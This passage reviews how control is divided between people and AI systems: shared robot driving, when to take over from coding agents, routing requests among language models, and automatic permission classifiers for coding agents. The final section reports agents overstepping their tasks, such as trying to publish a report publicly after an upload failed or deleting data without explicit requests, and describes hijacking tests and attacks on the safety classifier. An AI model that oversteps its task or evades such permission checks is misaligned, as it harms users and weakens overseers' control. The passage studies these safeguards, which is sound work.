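The differences in time and workload were not statistically significant, but the others were. (The paper prints a *p*-value of 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.) Operators blamed most collisions on conflicts, which left them steering round obstacles in tight spaces while control kept switching.

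The experiment did not test the two new kinds of information separately. Knowing that the operator is exploring directly addresses the conflict with the hazard signs, so it may account for most of the improvement. Even with both kinds, nearly five conflicts remained in runs of less than five minutes. The first rule also leaves a failing autopilot in control for as long as the operator looks away, so the robot still needs an alarm or a fallback agent.

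### When to take over from an AI agent

A person supervising an AI agent on a long coding task faces a similar decision. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although the file it had inspected contained that step. Errors like these stay in the agent's working material and can lead to others.

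A *Hawkes process* can describe clusters of errors, with each error temporarily raising the rate of further errors. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.2 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.6 to that rate, an effect that halves every 30 minutes. Just after two errors in quick succession, the rate is 1.4 an hour. If no more errors follow, it falls to 0.5 after an hour. A supervisor might reasonably take over just after the two errors and hand back control an hour later, even if the code has not changed.

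Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster in real records. They labelled the errors in 163 coding sessions and used some of them to fit two models, one with the history of errors and one without it. On 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors, the model with the history predicted the timing of errors better, an improvement equivalent to about 21 percent higher likelihood per error. History also helped predict failures in a second collection, of 950 agent runs. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding sessions are provisional.

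The takeover results come entirely from simulation. In the model, either the AI works alone, or a person directs the work with the AI's help and spends effort on checking. Checking makes one error less likely to cause another. The person costs more than the AI, and each handover carries a fee. A learning algorithm, Hawkes-PPO, sets the person's work and checking effort and the rate of switching between the two arrangements. At a rate of 2 an hour, for example, the next switch comes after 30 minutes on average and has a 39 percent chance of coming within 15. Controlling the rate suits gradual changes in supervision, but a critical error needs an immediate override or a verified fallback controller.

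The scores below combine the quality of the project with all the costs and risks, and higher is better.

| Arrangement | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Learned switching without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned switching with it | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best score with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

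When the algorithm had a running count of past errors but not their timing, it did worse than a person who kept control throughout. A count does not distinguish three errors in the last ten minutes from three spread over a day.

The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9 percent of the time if the tendency of errors to cause more errors was half its normal strength, 46 percent at normal strength, and 74 percent at one and a half times normal. Raising the person's fixed cost from 75 to 125 percent of its normal level cut their share from 76 to 14 percent. A higher handover fee made whoever started in control more likely to keep it, as in the driving example. An organisation would need to measure these quantities for its own agents and staff before using such a policy. The model also assumes that the supervisor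 notices every error immediately, but errors noticed late would have time to multiply before anyone took over.

### Switching on disagreement

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, propose a rule that does not require any estimate of errors. It compares how often the person and the AI have chosen each action in the current state. The difference between these two sets of frequencies, *P* and *Q*, is their *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

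*D* = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

The entropy *H* measures how unpredictable a choice is, and equals 1 for an even choice between two actions. *D* is 0 if the two agents behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action.

If *D* is at or below a lower threshold, the AI acts. If it is at or above an upper threshold, the person acts. In between, the simulation picks the person with probability *D* and otherwise picks the AI. For example, the thresholds might be 0.2 and 0.85, and the person might turn left 90 percent of the time. If the AI turns left half the time, *D* is 0.15 and the AI acts. If the AI turns left only 10 percent of the time, *D* is 0.53, so the person acts with that probability.

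The rule is easy to compute, but disagreement doesn't show which agent is right. If both agents have the same bad habit, the AI acts on it. If the AI has learned to avoid a mistake that the person still makes, the person gets control. In a continuing task, the middle range also causes frequent switching. If the arbiter draws again at every step and gives one agent control with a probability of 53 percent, control switches on about half the steps. With the earlier penalty of 2 per switch, this would add about 1.0 per step, as much as leaving the machine in charge of the hard stretch.

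Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó tested the rule only in a toy simulation with two states, two actions and no human participants. The simulated AI adjusts its behaviour towards whatever action the system carries out, whichever agent chose it. After 10,000 steps, the two agents behaved almost identically in most versions of the simulation. When they behave this similarly, the rule has the AI act nearly all the time. This shows that the AI learned to imitate the other agent, but the simulation did not test whether the resulting decisions were good.

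### Delay before switching back

A simple way to prevent rapid switching is to block further switches for a set time after each one. EMICS, for example, resets its average error after each switch and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds. This did not prevent the conflicts on the real robot, which took place over longer periods. A 20-second block might have given operators time to read a sign, but it would have left a neglected robot standing still for those 20 seconds.

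Waiting can also be worthwhile before the first switch, because the arbiter can learn whether a problem will last. In the driving example, suppose that half of all hard stretches last six steps and half last 30, and that the arbiter cannot tell them apart at the start. The average length is 18 steps, so taking over at once saves 18 × 0.3 − 4 = 1.4 on average. If the arbiter waits six steps, the short stretches are over and need no switch. The long ones have 24 steps left, so taking over then saves 24 × 0.3 − 4 = 3.2. Waiting therefore saves 1.6 on average, slightly more than taking over at once. Waiting would be worse if the hard stretch could cause a crash in its first six steps.

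Panagopoulos and colleagues mention two other approaches from earlier research. The first requires the other party's consent before control switches. The second lets the operator and the AI negotiate, with each gradually giving way. A consent rule would have let the operators finish reading the signs, but it fails when an operator is incapacitated or has lost contact with the robot, two of the situations where an automatic switch is most useful.

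People who decide for themselves when to switch tend to be slower to return to an agent than to leave it. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators took longer to return to autonomous driving after its reliability improved than they had taken to leave it. Some delay is sensible if the improvement may not last, but a designer who bases a switching threshold on operators' past switches, as the EMICS researchers did, may reproduce an excessive delay.

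### Warning time

EMICS announced each switch with an aircraft alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen, but only when the switch happened, so an operator who received control had no time to prepare. Panagopoulos and colleagues note that people who are tired, stressed or absorbed in another task may need longer to return their attention to driving. The time a driver needs determines how far ahead the arbiter must predict trouble. If a driver needs eight seconds and the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, the arbiter must identify a difficult stretch of road at least 240 metres before it begins.

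A good warning lowers the switching cost. Suppose the person in the driving example needs five steps to understand the situation, and the cost of 2 for taking over comes from driving badly during those steps. If the warning comes five steps early, the person can prepare while the machine is still driving, at an attention cost of 0.1 per step, or 0.5 in all. Taking over and handing back now costs 2.5 in total, so the takeover is worthwhile on any stretch of nine steps or more, down from 14.

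False alarms reduce this advantage. If a takeover follows only half the warnings, the burden of preparation is 1.0 per actual takeover. If one follows fewer than a quarter, that burden exceeds the harm from the bad driving it prevents. These figures apply only if people respond to every warning, and they may stop doing so after enough false ones. Where legal responsibility passes to the person along with control, the warning also determines whether they have a fair chance to meet that responsibility.

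### Losing the skill to take over

Even a well-timed warning cannot restore a skill the person has lost. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial processes. Operators of an automated plant get little practice at running it by hand, so their skills decline. They have to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also have to make sense of a situation they have not been controlling. Chiou and colleagues apply the same point to robots in their study of trust, writing that carelessly introduced automation can reduce operators' attention and awareness while leaving them with the tasks that are too subtle to automate.

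This undermines the assumption that each agent's behaviour is fixed. Suppose that lack of practice raises the person's cost on hard stretches from 0.6 to 0.8 a step. Their attention adds another 0.1, so having them take over now saves only 0.1 a step and is worthwhile only if the stretch lasts more than 40 steps. The arbiter therefore calls on the person less often, and their skill declines further. At a cost of 0.9, it would never call on them. Each decision is correct given the person's current ability, but together they eliminate the useful second agent that justified having an arbiter.

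A designer can prevent this by giving the person some control when they are not needed. In the example, letting the person drive 50 easy steps adds a cost of 14, with 10 from the worse driving and the attention and 4 from the two switches. If the practice keeps the person's cost per hard step at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the reduction offsets the added cost after 70 hard steps. An arbiter that plans only one journey at a time would never choose this, so the designer has to schedule the practice separately or include the person's future skill in the costs.

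## Routing requests between language models

Language models do not lose skill when an arbiter leaves them idle, and most requests to them are separate cases. The rule for single decisions therefore applies almost unchanged, with each model's price replacing the person's time, though designers still have to decide how much a right answer is worth. Designers can also run every model on the same past requests to get a joint record of errors, which is hard for hospitals to collect from people.

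### How a router chooses

A router works in two steps. A *predictor* estimates, from the request alone, each model's chance *p* of answering correctly. A *selector* then picks the model with the highest utility *U*, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, define as

*U* = (1 − λ) × *p* − λ × *c*

Here *c* is the model's price for the request, scaled to be comparable with a probability, and λ sets how much the price matters. At λ = 0 the router chooses by accuracy alone, and at λ = 1 by price alone.

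Suppose the strong model has a scaled price of 1, the cheap model 0.05, and λ is 0.1. The strong model has higher utility only if its chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than (0.1/0.9) × 0.95, or about 11 percentage points. If the cheap model has a 90 percent chance and the strong model 95 percent, the request goes to the cheap one. If the chances are 40 and 80 percent, it goes to the strong one.

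A router has to compare models by the price of the whole request rather than the price per token, because models differ in how much they write. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 large models on the same ten sets of questions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher price per token than GPT-5, but its total bill was 45 percent lower because GPT-5 used far more tokens.

The simplest predictor is nearest-neighbour search. An encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists. For a new request, the router finds the most similar past requests and counts how many each model got right. If the cheap model got 9 of the nearest 20 right and the strong model got 16, the router estimates their chances of getting the new request right at 45 and 80 percent. Other predictors group past requests into clusters and keep a score for each model in each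 cluster, or train a neural network to estimate the chances directly. With clusters, a designer can add a new model by running it on the stored requests, without retraining anything.

RouteLLM, an early router, chooses between one strong and one weak model. It estimates the chance that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and uses the strong model if that chance is above a threshold. As Moslem and Kelleher describe, its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They then improved it substantially by adding comparisons judged by a language model. Human votes are easier to get than verified answers, but people may prefer a wrong answer because it is better written than the right one.

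A company's own logs are of limited use for training a router because they usually contain only one model's answer to each request. Collecting the other models' answers is expensive. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 on fees and used about 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time to collect about 400,000 answers. Moslem and Kelleher describe two cheaper approaches. One corrects statistically for how the old system assigned requests to models. The other trains the router while it is in use, for example by treating a resubmitted request as a sign that the first answer was bad.

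### A cascade, step by step

FrugalGPT is an early cascade. It uses past requests to choose a short list of models and a threshold for each step, then uses the same list for every new request. The first model answers, and a small language model scores the answer for reliability. If the score is above the threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the request goes to the next model on the list.

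Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per request and a strong model costs 20. Of 1,000 requests, the cheap model gets 700 right. The strong model gets 95 percent of those 700 right and 60 percent of the other 300, or 845 in all. A checker sends the strong model 80 percent of the requests the cheap model gets wrong and 10 percent of those it gets right.

1. The cheap model answers all 1,000 requests, at a cost of 1,000.
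2. The checker accepts 690 answers, of which 630 are right and 60 are wrong.
3. It escalates the other 310 requests, 240 of which the cheap model got wrong and 70 right. This costs 6,200.
4. The strong model corrects 144 of the 240 errors. It also gets an average of 66.5 of the other 70 right, so it spoils 3.5 answers.

The cascade gets 630 + 144 + 66.5 = 840.5 requests right, or 84.05 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the strong model. Excluding the checker, it costs 7.2 per request, 64 percent less than the strong model.

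The cascade comes this close despite missing a fifth of the errors. The strong model could have corrected 36 of the 60 errors that the checker accepted, but it would also have spoiled 31.5 of the 630 right answers that the checker left alone. Different checkers give very different results with the same two models:

| Arrangement | Errors escalated | Right answers escalated | Accuracy | Cost per request |
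|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | none | none | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| Random escalation | 31% | 31% | 74.5% | 7.2 |
| The checker above | 80% | 10% | 84.05% | 7.2 |
| A more cautious checker | 95% | 40% | 85.7% | 12.3 |
| A perfect checker | 100% | none | 88.0% | 7.0 |
| Strong model alone | all | all | 84.5% | 20.0 |

In the example, random escalation costs the same as using the checker but is almost ten points less accurate. The cautious checker is more accurate than the strong model alone because it still keeps 60 percent of the cheap model's right answers.

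More than half of the money spent on the strong model is wasted. Of the 6.2 spent per request, 2.9 pays for corrections, 1.4 for redoing requests that the cheap model got right, and 1.9 for requests that both models get wrong. A better checker would estimate how much the strong model is likely to improve the answer. AutoMix, a cascade that Moslem and Kelleher describe, similarly keeps the cheap model's answer when the request looks too hard for either model.

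The checker's cost can cancel most of the savings. If checking costs 1 per request, the total is 8.2. If the checker is a large model that costs 10 per request, the total is 17.2, close to the strong model's 20. The savings also shrink as the two models get closer in price. If the strong model cost only twice as much as the cheap one, the same cascade would save 19 percent before the checker's cost. Escalated requests also take longer, because the user waits for both models.

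### When a model's confidence is a poor guide

Checking the model's own confidence takes the least computation, but the number a model gives when it states its confidence is often uninformative. Moslem and Kelleher cite a comparison of eight confidence measures for small models, in which stated confidence matched correctness poorly, whether the model gave it with the answer or in reply to a follow-up question. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did better, as did *probes*, small programs trained to predict errors from a model's internal activity. On the fifth of requests where the small models were most confident, they did as well as a large model.

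Probes need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models seldom have. They also need labelled examples. Probes that work on text become much less reliable when the request includes an image.

Confidence is least useful when the model's mistakes are consistent. The small Qwen models that Saketos and colleagues tested could give the same wrong answer 20 times in a row, and a cascade that relied on that agreement would accept it. If confidence is distributed the same way for right and wrong answers, the checker does no better than escalating at random, and the cascade in the example falls from 84 to 74.5 percent.

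A checker can avoid some of this by using evidence from outside the model, such as the results of running code written for a programming request. In one cascade that Moslem and Kelleher describe, each model writes several solutions and a set of tests, and the cascade escalates the request unless the best solution passes enough of them. This catches code that doesn't work as intended, but if a model misinterprets the request, its tests may contain the same mistake. Translation services have long used separate programs to estimate the quality of translations, and send only those rated poor to a stronger model.

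Designers can also make a model's self-assessment more useful. AutoMix shows the small model a few worked examples of checking an answer before asking it to check its own. Earlier studies had found such checks unreliable for correcting answers, but AutoMix found them informative enough to help decide when to pass a request to a larger model. Self-REF trains the model to mark each answer as high or low confidence.

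### Combining a router and a cascade

A router can send obviously hard requests straight to the strong model and leave the rest to a cascade. In the worked example, suppose the router can identify 100 requests that the cheap model always gets wrong. Skipping the cheap model saves only 0.1 per request, but it also improves accuracy. The cascade's checker would have accepted 20 of the 100 wrong answers, and the strong model answers 12 of those 20 requests correctly. Accuracy rises to 85.25 percent and the cost to 7.5, so the combination is more accurate than the strong model alone at well under half the price.

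Moslem and others developed CRE-Router, which groups requests into clusters and assigns each cluster to the most cost-effective model. A classifier then checks the answers from the efficient models and escalates the poor ones, but does not check answers from a strong model. They measured cost as time and found that the choice of measure changed the allocation, since a model that writes quickly but at great length takes little time per token but a long time per request.

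*Cascade routing*, a method from 2025, combines routing and cascading. After each answer, it recalculates which model is best to try next, and it can skip models or change their order. Its developers found that its success depended mainly on how well it estimated the quality of answers. As a middle option between a cheap model and a strong one, a system called BEST-Route can take several answers from the cheap model and keep the best.

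### Many routers, nearly the same accuracy

Developers of new routers usually report that theirs beats earlier ones, but each tests on different models and questions. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions, with six encoders. With price left out, the five best methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and these differences were not statistically significant.

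Nearest-neighbour search was among the top three methods on every benchmark. It averaged 76.95 percent, compared with 77.01 percent for the best method, a trained classifier called Zooter. Some methods did much worse, and the weakest averaged 66 percent, so the choice of method still matters. When the researchers included price in the comparison on one benchmark, the leading methods were just as close.

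Even the best combination of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark. Some of this gap could come from lucky guesses, so Lu and colleagues had the models answer one set of questions ten times and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its answers were correct. About 93 percent of the gap remained, so luck explains little of it.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLMRouterBench, which covers 21 datasets, 33 models and ten routers. One part of the benchmark tests whether a router can combine 20 small models of similar size. The best single model scored 68.0 percent, the four leading routers between 70.3 and 71.9 percent, and the oracle 91.6 percent. A fifth router scored 61.3 percent, below the best single model.

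Using the best small model for each dataset on every question in that dataset would have scored 73.1 percent, more than any router achieved. This suggests, as Li and colleagues also conclude, that the routers mostly learned to tell mathematics from programming or medicine. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, which makes this kind of sorting easier than it would be with a company's mixed traffic. A few hand-written rules might achieve much of the same gain.

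Li and colleagues point out that RouterArena, a public leaderboard for routers, reports only overall performance and that each routing system on it uses its own set of models. A system can therefore rank highly because it has better models to choose from, even if it chooses among them poorly.

### Why routers fall short of the oracle

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that routers learn which models are good overall but cannot predict which will succeed on a particular request. This matters mainly for requests that only a few models can answer, because most models get easy requests right.

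On 14 percent of the questions in a benchmark with nine models, only one, two or three models were right. These questions accounted for about 65 percent of the gap between the routers and the oracle. A router using nearest-neighbour search picked a correct model for 34 percent of them, barely better than the 11 to 33 percent expected from picking at random. The routers kept choosing the models with the best overall records, although the right answers to these questions were spread much more evenly across the nine.

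Two routers can choose different models and still be about equally accurate. On one benchmark, two leading routers could pick different models for as many as 70 percent of the questions. But each router gained about as many right answers from these differences as it lost, and the typical gap in accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 points.

A lack of training data might also explain the plateau. To test this, Lu and colleagues expanded the training set for the nine models from 23,027 to 302,371 questions. They also tried a larger encoder and *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the encoder itself to the task of routing. The gains are averages over eight routers:

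| Change | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.42 |
| 13 times as much data | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

With extra data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning, the routers averaged 69.38 percent, 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour search reached the same figure with the extra data and larger encoder but no fine-tuning. A designer with more data can therefore get much of the benefit without training a neural network.

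These results support the proposed cause but do not prove it. A better encoder might still find signs in the request that the six tested encoders missed. Lu and colleagues think further progress will probably need information beyond the request, such as the beginning of a model's answer or its confidence after a first attempt. A cascade already has such information, but how well it uses it depends on the checker.

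### What routing saves

The stronger argument for routing is cost, because even a router that cannot identify the right model for a hard question can save money by recognising questions that a cheap model will answer well. In the other part of LLMRouterBench, the routers chose among large models from 2025, the best of which was GPT-5. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM chose only between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper model. Avengers-Pro, which uses clusters, chose among all 13 models and has a setting for how much weight to give price.

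| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Cost relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | 6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | 100% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 47% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | 89% |
| Avengers-Pro, low-cost setting | 60.4% | 11% |
| Avengers-Pro, middle setting | 66.2% | 70% |
| Avengers-Pro, high-accuracy setting | 68.6% | 98% |
| Oracle | 85.7% | 18% |

At its best setting for cost, Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7 percent lower cost. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the setting from 101 after seeing the results. Several of them also developed Avengers-Pro, so the result is not fully independent. Lu and colleagues ranked it fourth in their comparison, within a quarter of a point of the best, but they based its overall rank on accuracy alone.

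RouteLLM provides more independent evidence, though its saving was smaller. It cost 11 percent less than GPT-5 and was 1.7 points more accurate. All of the improvement came from two of the ten datasets, one of short factual questions and one of open-ended instructions. On most of the others, it sent almost every request to GPT-5.

A useful test of any router or cascade is to compare it with a random mixture of the same two models at the same cost. Sending a random 44 percent of requests to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost as much as FrugalGPT and scored 60.2 percent, slightly more than the cascade's 59.7 percent. At RouteLLM's cost, a random mixture would have scored 64.7 percent, three points less than RouteLLM. FrugalGPT's result shows that having the cheap model's answer helps little if the checker cannot judge it. The result comes from one pair of models and one way of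 training the checker, so it doesn't show that cascades fail in general.

The oracle answered 85.7 percent of questions correctly. It cost only 18 percent as much as GPT-5 because it picked the cheapest model whenever several were right. No real router can match this, but a cheap model could clearly have answered many of the expensive requests.

### Commercial routers

Routers are now part of many products, including ChatGPT. Li and colleagues tested the automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models. On nine of the datasets, the router averaged 49.7 percent and GPT-5 averaged 65.6 percent. The router cost about 77 percent as much as GPT-5. GPT-5 was among the models the router could choose, so always using GPT-5 would have given customers far better answers. The test used the models that OpenRouter offered in December 2025 and provides little evidence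 about other companies' routers or later versions of this one.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released its own router on 30 September 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that assesses each request and weighs the expected quality of the answer against the price. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores how complex and how ambiguous the request is, how much is at stake, and how much the request depends on earlier context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5, but it cost a third as much.

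Whether the router is worth using depends on the cost of a failure. If Opus 5.5 costs $1 per task, the router saves about $67 on 100 tasks but causes ten more failures, so it is worthwhile only if finding and repairing a failure costs less than about $6.70. That may be true of draft product descriptions, but a programmer's time could cost more than that in the first few minutes of looking for a bug. A single model that costs a third as much as Opus 5.5 is also a useful comparison, since it might do just as well as the router.

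LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to many models, compares two of its own routers in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*. Both saved about 58 percent compared with always using the most expensive model. Against that model, the router that compares the meaning of requests had a win rate of 46.8 percent, and the router that scores complexity had a win rate of 41.5 percent. Ties counted as half a win, so 50 percent would mean equal quality. On 90 questions with checkable answers, the two routers got 82 and 71 right, respectively. The test is small and was run by the vendor, but it shows that two routers with the same saving can differ noticeably in quality. LiteLLM also uses a random control, which sends the same number of requests to each price level but picks the requests at random.

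Some products let customers set the trade-off. The coding tool Cursor offers modes called Cost, Balance and Intelligence, and choosing one is like setting λ in the utility formula. By default, Cursor does not show which model handled a request, so it is harder for users to notice when the router chooses badly.

A lower bill does not by itself show that a router works. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) attributes the saving on the company's automatic code reviewer to both routing and prompt caching, in which a provider charges less for text that a model has recently processed. The two can conflict in a long session, because a new model has to process the whole history at full price. Suppose a strong model costs $5 per million input tokens, or 50 cents if they are cached, and a cheap model costs $1. If the strong model has cached a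 history of 50,000 tokens, processing it again costs 2.5 cents, compared with 5 cents on the cheap model. Switching to the cheap model then saves money only if its output is cheaper by enough to make up the difference, or if the session stays with it long enough to use its own cache.

Long sessions also make it harder to judge what is at stake in a request. InfoQ notes that practitioners have raised this problem about Cloudflare's router. In the middle of an agent's task, a message as short and simple as "Yes, go ahead" may authorise the deletion of a database.

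## Deciding which actions of an AI agent need a person's approval

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In a long session it may propose hundreds of actions. Most are harmless, but a few could delete a database or publish a password. Approving everything in advance leaves no check on these, but a programmer who has to approve every action cannot leave the agent to work and soon stops reading the requests. An arbiter can let the agent carry out most actions alone and refer the rest to the programmer.

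### How approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. The ways users avoid the requests are stronger evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code.

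*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower than reported.

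Careful reading is not always enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic review. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to the rest. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out a fixed order of decisions:

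1. Fixed rules apply first. The user or an employer can list actions that always run, never run or always need a person's approval. Auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead, with a few exceptions.
3. A second language model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, such as commands that delete data or contact other computers.
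4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and either tries a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the person approves actions by hand. Approving the pending action turns auto mode on again.

In one case at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. Most blocks never reach a person, so auto mode is partly a veto on the agent and partly an arbiter between the agent and the user.

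Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the classifier's two stages, which work like a cascade. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the safe ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent.

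The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. The agent's justification for a bad action therefore cannot influence the classifier, and hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. However, the classifier may lack a fact it needs, such as whether the job that the agent proposes to cancel belongs to the user.

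A vague request does not authorise a destructive step. An agent asked to "clean up the repo" may not overwrite the code's shared history unless the request names that action. Anthropic also lets organisations define blocks that no request can lift.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can use. Only actions that need to leave the sandbox go to a separate reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so people received three requests instead of 720. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent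 of artificial cases of agents going too far.

Codex's reviewer, unlike Claude Code's classifier, receives the results of earlier commands and can look up missing facts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

### A test with 1,053 people

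Anthropic published a study in August 2026 comparing auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way. Auto mode then reviewed the same commands.

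| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. Adding the testers' review to auto mode's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

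The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue probably explains the drop in the testers' rate, although testers who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but 13.6 percent may not be the rate for programmers in general. Anthropic sells the product and paid for the study. The testers worked on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose by approving. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 31 percent said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

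A planted command also differs from ordinary risk in that it has little to do with what the user asked for, so a classifier can easily spot it by comparing it with the request. Real agents more often go slightly too far in doing what the user wanted. The March version of the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 such actions from real sessions at Anthropic, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

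### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm, meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a working company database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

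The sample includes only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and users mostly chose their own mode. People who work on sensitive systems may prefer manual approval, which would make those sessions more dangerous from the start. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If ten sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic's result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it cannot establish the size of the difference.

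Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile text, and none succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. Without permission checks, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

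### What independent studies found

Participants in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did much better than Anthropic's testers. The study recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of the seven.

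Several differences could explain the gap. The requests described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The session was short, and more than a third of the actions overstepped the task, which may have kept people alert. Some of the seven were also mild. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Participants blocked 68 percent of the others.

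A second group in the same study had a language model as arbiter. It let eight actions run and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped the task. The participants blocked those seven only 53.9 percent of the time and approved them otherwise. Testing an arbiter that refers actions to a person therefore requires testing the person's decisions as well as the arbiter's.

Automatic checkers have a different weakness. They can misjudge what the user meant to allow. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old test results without saying that it should leave colleagues' files alone. The agents' checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent, respectively,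 of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, and blocked 37, 10 and 31 percent of the actions that stayed within them. The samples are small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, and each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

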